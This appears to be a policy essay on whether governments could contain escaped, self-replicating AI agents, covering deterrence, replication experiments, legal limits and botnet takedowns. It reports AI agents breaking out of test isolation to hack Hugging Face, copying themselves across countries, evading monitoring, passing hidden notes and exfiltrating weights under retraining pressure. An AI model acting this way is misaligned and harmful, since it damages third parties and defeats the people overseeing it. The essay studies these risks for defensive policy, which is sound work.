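The best-known plan for restraining a rival without trusting it is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of Scale AI. They reason that a country with sole control of superintelligence might overpower every other country, including those with nuclear weapons. Its rivals could not rely on its good intentions, so they would attack its project to build superintelligence before it succeeded. If every country knows this, none has much to gain from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

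A government might sabotage a rival's project in escalating steps, first spying on it, then secretly damaging it, then attacking it openly through computer networks, and finally bombing its data centres. Hendrycks and the others want rivals to make these steps clear in advance, so that neither mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also want states to develop better cyberattacks so that they can avoid bombing, and to build data centres in remote places, where a strike would kill fewer people.

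MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests, because it relies on striking first to prevent a rival's success rather than on threatening to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to US attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. The clearest trigger they propose is fully automated AI research, because it could produce superintelligence quickly and cause people to lose control.

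Critics doubt that governments could recognize a rival's bid for superintelligence in advance. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior US officials in January 2025, partly because its developers had found ways to manage with less hardware. Spies who count chips may miss a breakthrough like that. They may also see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence. If each side expects the other to strike on such evidence, each has a reason to strike first. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* similarly argues that deterrence works only if other countries can detect dangerous progress and stop it in time.

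Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race and would exist without their plan. They cite projections that fully automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to react. Researchers at RAND objected that a determined country would lose no more from an attack than from giving up voluntarily. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats could still make such a country spend more on protection or choose less risky methods. Their first reply is fair, but a government that prepares to bomb data centres on uncertain evidence may add to the danger the race already creates. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation from current relations between the United States and China, and that most past sabotage between states took place during wars.

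### Whether sabotage would stop scattered copies

MAIM is a plan for stopping a rival from building advanced AI, and it depends on the project being large. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that leading AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too big and hot to hide easily underground. An AI agent that has already escaped might be running on a few dozen chips in each of ten countries. Bombing one site would leave the others running, and the attacker would probably not know where they were.

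It is also unclear whom to threaten. Deterrence works on a government that can choose to stop. If an agent has escaped into a Chinese company's servers, the Chinese government may not know it is there, and may be one of its victims. If Washington bombed the servers, it would lose the help of the Chinese police, who are best able to find the agent's other copies.

The threat could be more useful before any agent escapes. If it discouraged governments from letting machines carry out AI research with little supervision, agents able to escape might appear later, or under better control. But it could also lead a frightened government to move its chips into smaller, secret sites, where foreign spies and its own safety inspectors would have more trouble monitoring the work. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation, but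 a government that expected an attack might not take that advice.

Ordinary deterrence is more promising against a system that a rival runs on purpose, because the rival government has something to lose. US generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no cyberattack has brought down the US power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja take this as a sign that even vague threats can work, although rivals may have had other reasons to hold back. Such a threat would limit what the rival did with its system but would not shut the system down.

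Hendrycks and Khoja hope that mutual threats will push governments towards a verified deal, not permanently replace one. They expect rivals to accept inspections only if those rivals also have some way to stop violations. MIRI's draft treaty relies on sabotage if a member breaks the rules and sanctions fail. The two plans differ most over whether the agreement or the threats should come first.

### The forecast that cooperation will follow a crisis

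The London policy institute Chatham House agrees that the United States and China will not make a serious agreement under present conditions, but it does not conclude that they should do without one. The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, so it has little reason to accept international limits. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to secret model weights and training methods. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, think that rapid progress may become possible only after an AI disaster has made the harm from inaction too great.

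Wilkinson and colleagues are making a forecast, and they say they do not consider crises desirable. They base the forecast on history. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to international rules on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new rules for banks and an international board to monitor the financial system. They also warn, from their study of the COVID-19 pandemic, that governments can respond to a disaster separately and badly. They found that crises produced better agreements when the institutions, experts and monitoring equipment already existed.

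They therefore want governments to prepare now. Diplomats could draft treaties ready to sign, and governments could open private channels to one another and give their AI safety institutes formal powers to act in an emergency. Engineers could develop procedures for shutting models down. Supporters of an agreement want much of this today, and a government that distrusts its rival could do a good deal of it at home.

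The forecast may underestimate the chance of small steps toward cooperation. Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel in September 2026 without a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and Wilkinson and colleagues accept that limited cooperation is possible in narrow areas. A crisis might also encourage less cooperation than the forecast suggests. If an American AI agent shut down hospitals in China, Beijing might treat it as an attack, and both governments might become less willing to share information.

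The historical comparison is also weaker for escaped agents. The reactor at Chernobyl stayed where it was while governments worked out what to do, and they had years to negotiate better rules before another accident on that scale. They would not have that time with an agent that was copying itself. A first disaster could prompt an agreement that prevents a second, but only if people had managed to contain the first with whatever arrangements they already had.

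## Whether AI agents can keep running beyond their developer's reach

Researchers have mostly tested whether an AI agent can set up a working copy of itself on another machine. There is much less evidence on whether an agent would do this without being told to, and even less on whether its copies would last for months while people were searching for them.

In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on 86 tasks covering four parts of self-replication: getting resources, copying out the model's weights, installing them on new machines, and staying there for long periods. The models succeeded at many of the tasks and were improving quickly, but the researchers did not think any of the five posed a credible threat of self-replication.

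Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai found that AI agents could already copy themselves. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, their agents, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, made working copies in 70% of attempts. In an earlier Fudan experiment, neither of the two models tested refused an instruction to replicate in any of ten trials. But the agents that succeeded 70% of the time already had access to the machine they were copying themselves to, so the task was closer to installing software than to escaping. Pan, one of the Fudan researchers, has said that the work does not prove AI models are about to spread uncontrollably, though it gives good reason to assess the risk before autonomous agents are more widely used.

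### Copies in four countries

In May 2026 Palisade Research, a US non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested whether an AI model could break into other computers and copy itself onto them. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes the test, which used four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, hosted by three cloud companies. The researchers started Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, on the Canadian machine and told it to break into the next machine and install a copy of itself there. The copy in the United States received the same instruction and broke into the machine in Finland, where it installed another copy, which then did the same in India.

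The three moves took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened. The researchers then ended the experiment, although the copy in India was working and could have continued. In a real escape, four governments would have had copies on their territory in under three hours.

The team also ran many single-step tests, in which an agent had to break into one machine and leave a model there that answered requests. The table gives the results for five of the models.

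| Model doing the work | Model it copied | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 48 | 16 (33%) | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 47 | 9 (19%) | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 2 (6%) | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 29 (81%) | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 12 (33%) | 46 |

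Claude and GPT could not copy themselves because their weights were on their developers' servers, so they installed an open-weight model instead. Anthropic could have cut off Opus 4.6 at any moment, but the copies of Qwen that Opus had already installed would have kept running.

An agent with a one-in-three chance of copying itself to a new machine could still spread, because it can try another machine when it fails. If each agent tried three suitable machines per round, it would make one new copy on average, so the number of agents would double each round if nobody removed any. If the agent had only one try at each step, with an independent one-in-three chance each time, a chain of three steps would succeed only about once in 27 attempts.

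Palisade's researchers think that finding suitable machines, meaning ones that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with the right chips, is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, though they did not test this. In their experiment, they built the target websites themselves and gave each one a single, easy flaw. The targets had no firewall or intrusion detection, and they stored login details where real websites rarely keep them. They also had the right chips and enough disk space, and the agent knew which machine to attack.

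Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, calling the result "more a worm with a planner attached". A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. The description is fair, but the planner makes a difference because an ordinary worm can exploit only the flaws its author prepared it for, whereas Palisade's agent found a different flaw on each machine without being told what to look for.

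Defenders could also look for signs of copying, since each copy of Qwen3.5-122B required moving about 119 gigabytes and then running expensive chips hard. But AI companies do both every day, so the activity may not stand out. Palisade's researchers say each copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, and cite a 2024 figure of ten days for the typical organisation to notice an intruder.

### Small models on cheap devices

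An agent may not need a data centre's chips. Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) warned on 12 October, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, that small models might be only months from copying themselves across devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. Nobody could switch off such a network from one place, though the number of copies might take days to double. They found that a model with 9 billion parameters could get another model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them.

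A larger open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, did complete the whole sequence. *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that the researchers had it spread an 8-billion-parameter model across eight devices on an isolated network. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. The article also reports that passing troubleshooting notes from one generation to the next raised the rate of successful installations from 45% to as much as 84%.

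Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) object that this was not self-replication, because the model in charge was running elsewhere. They have a point, since GLM-5.2 did the work and the devices received a much smaller model, which probably could not have continued on its own. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that the researchers had also removed some security steps. The researchers were open about these limits. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes them as saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" and notes that they treated the results as an upper bound.

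In a separate test, Zhou and Freeman bought 15 television boxes for about $55 each and ran a model with 26 billion parameters across them. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 500-token answer would take about 21 minutes. 量子位 reports their estimate that a network of two million devices, a size the criminal network Kimwolf has reached, would roughly match the output of 40 H100 chips. That would be useful to a gang sending scam emails, but it is tiny compared with the computing power a government or large company can use against it.

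Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026) gives their forecast some support. The researchers asked models to write code that could replicate a language model, and counted a success only if the copies could make further copies. Five of nine leading models succeeded, as did Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B, which are both small enough to run on a single data-centre chip. All eighteen models that the researchers ran in compressed form on their own machines failed. Some models of around 30 billion parameters can therefore write self-replicating code, but writing it is easier than getting it onto a stranger's device.

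### The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and attacked another company without being instructed to. OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet.

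On 8 July the agents got round the isolation and reached the internet. They worked out that Hugging Face might have material that would help with their test questions, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its live systems. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They went from a single machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

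Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and linked it to the break-in the next day, twelve days after the agents had reached the internet. It had missed earlier signs. In late June a monitoring tool detected unusual activity by the agents, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. In early July OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline, made some repairs, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

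The agents had put software on Hugging Face's machines and were sending it instructions, but the models themselves ran in OpenAI's research environment, on computers that OpenAI controlled, so OpenAI could stop them. Hugging Face could also shut the agents out of its own systems. Neither company needed a foreign government's help or had to search the world for copies of the models.

Even so, OpenAI took nine days to stop everything. It ended the tests on 20 July and reported that it had shut down all work using that family of research models by 23 July. Two days later it halted all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It then found another version from the same family still in light use and shut it down on 29 July. A government looking for copies of a model on other people's machines should expect to need longer than OpenAI needed on its own.

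Stopping a model does not remove the access its agents have gained, and other agents or people may be able to use that access. On 19 July, agents using a different research model found secret keys that the earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems, and used them to regain administrator access to an internal service.

Anthropic's models also broke into real systems during tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the test connected to the internet, so the models did not have to break out first. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and they treated real systems as part of the exercise.

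### How long an agent could hide inside an AI company

Two months before the Hugging Face break-in, METR published a study of rogue deployments, in which agents use their developer's computers without permission. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to 80,000 Hours, METR concluded that agents could start small rogue deployments at all four companies but would struggle to hide them from an investigation.

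David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic for the study, looking for ways that a hostile version of Claude might escape notice. He found that it could probably get enough unmonitored computing power to run about one copy of a leading model. But it would have to take many actions to achieve much, and he expected Anthropic to catch it within a few days, or weeks at most. This was one person's estimate for one company, based on the models and monitoring in place in spring 2026.

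Poor judgement was the models' main weakness. METR gave Anthropic's best internal models 32 strategies for evading the company's monitoring, half good and half bad, and the models did little better than chance at telling which was which. They also made obvious mistakes, such as disguising commands in ways that drew attention to them.

OpenAI's experience suggests that Rein's estimate may be too optimistic for a company that misses the early signs. OpenAI's agents had been passing notes to one another through an internal service since May. One team noticed some of this that month, but in early July the incident responders still did not understand its significance.

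An agent hiding inside a company is also still far from having its own copy of the weights abroad. At Anthropic and OpenAI, two people had to approve any access to the weights, so an agent would have needed to persuade or deceive someone. 80,000 Hours knew of no such rule at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek.

### Which models could hide

To run at a reasonable speed, a model needs its weights to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. The memory needed is the number of parameters multiplied by the number of bytes used to store each one. A model with 27 billion parameters at two bytes each needs 54 gigabytes, which fits on one 80-gigabyte chip and leaves 26 gigabytes for working memory. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each needs 1,000 gigabytes, which takes 13 of these chips.

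| Parameters | Bytes for each | Memory for the weights | 80 GB chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 2 | 54 GB | 1 |
| 122 billion | 1 | 122 GB | 2 |
| 1 trillion | 1 | 1,000 GB | 13 |
| 2 trillion | 0.5 | 1,000 GB | 13 |

These are minimums. Thirteen chips would leave only 40 gigabytes for working memory, so an operator would probably use two eight-chip servers, as with Kimi K3.

The cost of running a model rises with the number of chips it needs. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* gives a rental price of $1 to $2 an hour for the single chip that ran Qwen3.6-27B, or about $700 to $1,500 a month. Two H100s cost $5 to $8 an hour, and at that rate thirteen would cost roughly $24,000 to $38,000 a month. A small model's files are also faster to move. Over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, 54 gigabytes take 72 minutes and 1,000 gigabytes take about 22 hours.

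A model like Qwen3.6-27B could therefore hide almost anywhere that has one good chip, including a university laboratory or a small company's rented server. In compressed form it would fit on the graphics card of an expensive gaming computer. A model with a trillion parameters could run in an ordinary office, but it would need two large servers, and whoever owned or rented them would probably notice if an intruder took them over. Small models can hide more easily but are less able to outwit the people looking for them. That weakness may not protect anyone for long, because small models are improving quickly. In Palisade's tests Qwen3.6-27B did as well as GPT-5.4, although the two used different software.

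Developers of the leading closed models do not usually publish their sizes, so nobody outside can do this sum for them.

An agent can avoid needing its own hardware to run a model by copying only its instructions and memory and continuing to use a hosted model. *Personality self-replicators* describes agents like those that run on the open-source program OpenClaw. These agents only have to copy a small set of text files. The company serving the model can still stop such an agent by cutting off its access, unless the agent finds another model.

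An escaped agent may easily find another model to run on if its developer cuts it off. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers once told Claude Opus 4.6 to do a task using an account with GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. The account had run out of credit, so Opus searched the internet for a free model and used that instead. An escaped agent could do the same, and it would have plenty to choose from because so many companies now serve open-weight models. To stop it, all of them would have to recognise the agent and refuse it.

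### Whether agents would try to copy themselves

As of late 2026, it is well established that AI agents can copy themselves onto easy targets. Nobody has publicly shown an agent completing the whole process against defended machines that it had to find for itself. A fair test would put an agent on a realistic replica of a company's network, with the usual defences and security staff, and give it no list of targets. Palisade's success rates would be a poor predictor of the result because its paper was published in May and doesn't cover newer models.

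In all the replication experiments described here, people told the agents to copy themselves. A criminal group or an intelligence service could do the same, and might find a self-copying agent useful for spying or extortion. Refusals would not delay them for long. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, but how often it refused depended heavily on how the researchers described the task, and anyone who holds the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

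The evidence that agents would copy themselves without being told to is much weaker. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts, even though the success rate in its replication tests had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. Researchers have provoked attempts under particular conditions. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents describing plans to retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. The paper also cites Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that more than half of the models they tested tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a group of servers.

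The Hugging Face incident suggests a more ordinary motive, which is finishing a task. OpenAI describes the break-in as a by-product of the agents' efforts to solve their test questions, and the research model had been trained to be very persistent. An agent with a hard task and too little computing power has a similar reason to take more, and a second copy might help it finish, even if it has no wish to survive. Such an agent might stop when the task was done, but it would be unsafe to assume so if the task has no clear end.

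A single well-documented case of an agent copying itself to an unapproved machine in normal use, without being instructed to or facing a staged threat, would show that this can happen. Showing that it is rare would be harder, because investigators would have to search the records of millions of ordinary runs, and developers and their customers hold most of those records.

### Whether the copies would last

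No published experiment comes close to testing whether AI agents can keep running long-term. Palisade's chain ran for under three hours before the researchers ended it, and nobody was trying to catch it. OpenAI's agents were active for longer, but they ran on OpenAI's computers and at its expense.

An agent that rents servers would have to earn money, as in METR's 2024 scenario of self-financing agents. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 received $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as it could. In four runs it made nothing, so it could not have paid for even one chip once its starting money ran out. Newer models may do better, and an agent that commits fraud has more ways to make money than an honest one.

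An agent doesn't have to pay for the machines it hijacks, as Palisade's experiment showed, but their owners can turn them off. The owner of a busy AI server would soon notice it slowing down, while a family might never notice that its television box was running part of a language model. Copies on cheap devices could therefore last longer than copies on AI servers, though they would do much less.

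The population of AI agents grows if each copy makes more than one new copy on average before somebody removes it, and dies out if the average stays below one. Zhou and Freeman estimate a doubling time of several days, which would mean that defenders had to remove half of all copies in each such period just to stop the number rising. Laboratory success rates measure only the agents' ability to copy themselves. Their survival also depends on how quickly people find copies and clean the machines, which varies enormously for ordinary malicious software.

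A trial lasting several months could measure an agent's full ability to keep running beyond its developer's reach. Researchers would need a large, closed network with realistic defences, where agents had to pay for their computing power and professional security teams hunted them. They would have to repeat the trial with each new generation of models. A real escape would also provide evidence, but only if somebody noticed it. The agents best able to survive would be the hardest to find, so the lack of reports of long-lived rogue agents is only weak evidence that none exist.

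## Whether one government can stop AI agents on another country's machines

If an AI agent is running on servers abroad and the host country agrees to help, the host country's police can switch off the machines at the data centre. If the host country refuses or can't answer in time, another government might try to stop the agent over the internet. International law mostly forbids this, although governments disagree about how strictly. Police have removed unwanted software from computers in many countries at once, but usually with far more cooperation than a rival would offer.

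### The rule against acting on another state's territory

In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turks died. When the *Lotus* docked in Constantinople, Turkey arrested the French officer who had been on watch. France complained that Turkey had no right to try a Frenchman for something done at sea. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled for Turkey. It held that a state has wide freedom to apply its laws to events abroad, but may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" without permission. Turkey had made the arrest in its own port, so it had not broken this rule.

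An FBI agent who deletes a file in Shanghai from a desk in Virginia never enters China, so the judgment doesn't obviously settle the matter. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which legal experts invited by a NATO-backed centre in Estonia applied existing law to cyber operations, gives a similar example. Police take over the control server of a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, in another country without its consent, to get evidence for a prosecution. The experts thought this would violate the other country's sovereignty, since only its own government may do police work there. They also agreed that remotely stopping equipment from working can violate sovereignty, but they disagreed about milder effects, which might include deleting one program from a server that otherwise keeps running.

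The manual is not a treaty, and some governments reject part of its reasoning. In 2018 Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, said that sovereignty is a general principle and does not by itself prohibit particular cyber operations. In the British view, an operation is unlawful if it coerces another state in matters that state is entitled to decide for itself. Quietly deleting a rogue agent from a private company's server might not count as coercion, though it could still be a crime under the host country's law. France, Germany and the Netherlands treat sovereignty as a rule that a cyber operation can break, and China insists on its sovereignty over networks on its territory.

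Governments' actions may matter more than their legal arguments. In *Exploring Law Enforcement Hacking as a Tool Against Transnational Cyber Crime*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Wilde and Landi (2024) observe that states broadly agree that intrusions across borders can violate sovereignty, and also that there are often good reasons for them. If police forces routinely hack foreign machines and no government protests, the practice may gradually become accepted law. But a lack of protest over the hacking of criminals' servers would be weak evidence that China accepts the same treatment for a state laboratory.

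### A host state that refuses to act

A host state also has a duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to harm foreign countries. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, killing 44 sailors. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible in 1949, because it must have known about the mines and had given no warning. A government that has received evidence of harm can't easily plead ignorance, so a victim has a good reason to send the host its evidence early. Just Security describes a duty of care over AI agents that would cover malfunctions as well as misuse.

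The same judgment weighs against a victim acting alone. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent. The court found that this violated Albanian sovereignty, even though Albania had failed in its own duties. A government that deleted an agent from servers in an uncooperative country would be in much the same position, although it could claim greater urgency than the British navy, which swept the channel partly to collect the mines as evidence.

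The government deleting the agent would have two other legal arguments. One is that the deletion is a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state may use to make another state stop breaking the law. A countermeasure must be proportionate, and the target state must have broken the law first. Just Security points out that an AI agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state, and that states are usually responsible only for harm they could foresee. A host country that knew about the agent and protected it would be a legitimate target, but one that had looked for the agent and failed to find it probably would not be.

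The other argument is necessity, which can apply even if the host country is not at fault. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. The act must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state, and the acting state must not have helped to cause the danger. Suppose an agent in a data centre in country B is disabling hospitals in country A, and B refuses to intervene. If A deletes only the agent's files, its plea is fairly strong, unless it could have protected the hospitals by disconnecting them. If A blacks out the surrounding city, the plea fails. It may also fail if the agent escaped from a developer in A after A's government carelessly allowed the developer to test it. This condition could be a problem for the United States,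 where many AI developers are based. Courts have been strict about necessity. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea that environmental danger justified abandoning a dam project it had agreed with Czechoslovakia, partly because the danger was uncertain and Hungary had other ways to deal with it.

All of this assumes that A knows whether B is hosting an escaped agent or running one deliberately. RAND researchers ran an exercise four times in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers and had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that attribution shaped the international response.

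Companies may act faster than governments, but they face the same limits on acting across borders. Writing for CEPA, Roberto Baldoni, the founding head of Italy's national cybersecurity agency, proposes that governments authorise companies in advance to take narrow, reversible steps on systems they control, such as suspending an agent or revoking its access. He would require anyone entering a third country's systems to have a government's authorisation. A new White House memorandum allows vetted US companies to carry out specified surveillance of foreign criminal groups, with written approval for each operation. That approval can make an operation legal in the United States, but it does not mean the host country has consented. Surveillance could help find an agent, but it would not give anyone the right to delete it.

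### What botnet takedowns have achieved

The machines in a botnet usually contact a control server for instructions. Police who take over that server can send all of them a command at once, including one that deletes the malicious software. Such takeovers are the closest thing to a precedent for removing AI agents from computers in many countries.

The Conficker worm, which appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers, is an early case in which nobody sent such a command. Each day the worm generated a list of web addresses where it might find instructions, 250 at first and 50,000 in a later version. Microsoft and the organisations that run the internet's address system registered or blocked those addresses, with help from more than 100 national registries. This largely cut the worm off from its makers but left it on the machines. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten found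 in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) that nearly a million computers were still infected after six years, and that national clean-up centres had made no visible difference.

Police went further with Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to install other malicious software. The FBI began investigating in 2017, after an attack disabled a North Carolina school district's network for weeks. Eurojust and Europol's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) lists eight countries that took part in the takedown in January 2021, including Ukraine. Emotet had infected more than 1.6 million computers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. Nextgov's *Justice Notches Major Win with Global Botnet Takedown* (2021) reported that only 45,000 of them were in the United States. The FBI could therefore have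 done little at home. Foreign police took over servers in their own countries and replaced the malware with a file that cut the victims' computers off from the botnet. A US warrant covered the American computers. Emotet returned after almost a year, but European participants told Wilde and Landi that they considered this a success because they had expected it back within months.

The 2023 operation against Qakbot came closer to one government acting on machines everywhere. The FBI redirected the botnet's traffic to its own servers and used them to make infected computers "in the United States and elsewhere" download an uninstaller, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. The FBI had identified more than 700,000 infected computers, about 200,000 of them in the United States. The department named six other countries that took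 part and did not say whether any others had agreed. Most governments were unlikely to object to help against extortionists, but the operation shows that the FBI was willing to send a deletion command abroad. Qakbot began to reappear within months.

The French company Sekoia was much more cautious about PlugX, a worm that spreads on USB drives and that US prosecutors attribute to hackers paid by the Chinese government. In September 2023, its researchers took over the internet address of an abandoned PlugX control server for $7. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that about 2.5 million internet addresses in more than 170 countries contacted the server over the next six months, with 90,000 to 100,000 doing so each day. The same reply from the server could make any of the infected computers delete the worm.

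Sekoia gave its data to national authorities and asked them to decide whether to clean infected machines, SecurityWeek reported, though it could have sent the disinfection command worldwide itself. The company called this "sovereign disinfection", a phrase that Security Affairs' *French authorities launch disinfection operation to eradicate PlugX malware from infected hosts* also used. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reported that 34 countries asked for the data, 22 were interested in cleaning machines, and ten did so. Sekoia built the website they used in a week, but the legal work took much longer. In the United States, the FBI needed nine warrants between August 2024 and January 2025 to clean about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation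 to Delete Malware Used*.

| Botnet | Who acted | Infected machines | Timetable | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Companies and more than 100 national address registries | Millions | Appeared in 2008; coalition formed in 2009 | Nearly a million infected machines six years later |
| Emotet | Police and prosecutors in eight countries | 1.6 million | FBI investigation from 2017; takedown in January 2021 | Criminals rebuilt it in almost a year |
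| Qakbot | Police and prosecutors in seven countries | More than 700,000 | Takedown in August 2023 | It reappeared within months |
| PlugX | A French company, and authorities in ten countries | 90,000 to 100,000 internet addresses seen each day | Server taken over in September 2023; US clean-up ended in January 2025 | Infected USB drives, offline computers, and machines in countries that did not take part |

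Asking for consent limited the reach of the PlugX campaign, which sent its deletion command to 5,539 internet addresses, a small fraction of those that contacted the server on a typical day. Sekoia's researchers also faced an easier problem than an escaped agent would pose, because the worm's makers had abandoned it and a year's delay did little harm.

Even friendly governments can be slow. Prosecutors in Paris opened an inquiry into SocksEscort, a service that criminals used to disguise their internet traffic, in June 2024, after US authorities reported that some of its servers were in France (Paris prosecutor's office, 2026). France, the United States and the Netherlands acted jointly against it on 11 March 2026, 21 months later. Police often need that time to build a prosecution. They would presumably move faster in an emergency, but Palisade's test agent reached its fourth country in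 under three hours.

Sometimes police cannot ask the host country for consent because they don't know which country a machine is in. Since 2016, US judges have been able to issue one warrant for remote searches of computers whose location somebody has hidden. Wilde and Landi cite analysts who think such powers might in effect let police treat a machine of unknown location as a domestic one, which would give police operations potentially unlimited reach. The host country would then learn about an operation only afterwards, if at all.

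None of these cases involved a rival that objected to the clean-up. In December 2023 the FBI obtained a court order to delete software that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had put on hundreds of routers, but those routers were in the United States.

### Where the comparison with botnets fails

Every takedown in the table relied on the malware's need to contact something outside the infected machine. An AI agent that uses a hosted model has a similar weakness because it must contact that model, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. An agent that carries its own model can keep working without instructions. Police could seize any server it was using, but that would not let them send commands to its other copies, and a well-made agent would ignore commands from an unknown sender.

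An agent could also respond to the operation, unlike PlugX, which did nothing when Sekoia took over its control server. If an agent noticed that its copies in France were disappearing, it could move, change its passwords, or repair the flaw that the police were using to get in. The people who run botnets adapt too, but police can sometimes arrest them, while an escaped agent may have no one directing it.

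AI agents are easier targets than botnets in one respect. Emotet could run on an old office computer, but a capable model needs expensive chips, so there would probably be far fewer copies to find. Small models on cheap devices would be more like an ordinary botnet, and might last as long as Conficker.

### Controls built into chips

A government that could already control the chips in foreign servers would not need to break into the servers. The American company Nvidia designs most of the world's leading AI chips, so the United States is best placed to try such control. Two kinds of control are easy to confuse: location checks, which show where a chip is, and remote disabling, which stops it from working.

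The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in 2025, concerns the location of chips and aims to catch smugglers who send restricted ones to China. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several acceptable ways to check location, including visits to the site, certification by a US company that keeps control of the chips, and a "ping" to a trusted server.

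The ping works because signals can't travel faster than light. In optical fibre they cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a question and gets the answer 4 milliseconds later, the signal has travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 400 kilometres. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds to answer. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying its answer, but can't make it seem closer. The method fails if the owner extracts the secret key that identifies the chip and puts it in another device near the server.

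The US Chip Security Act would not give the government a way to shut down chips remotely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that the law does not require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch. If the bill became law, US officials might learn that some chips were in Chengdu, but they would not learn whether an AI agent was running on them and could not stop it.

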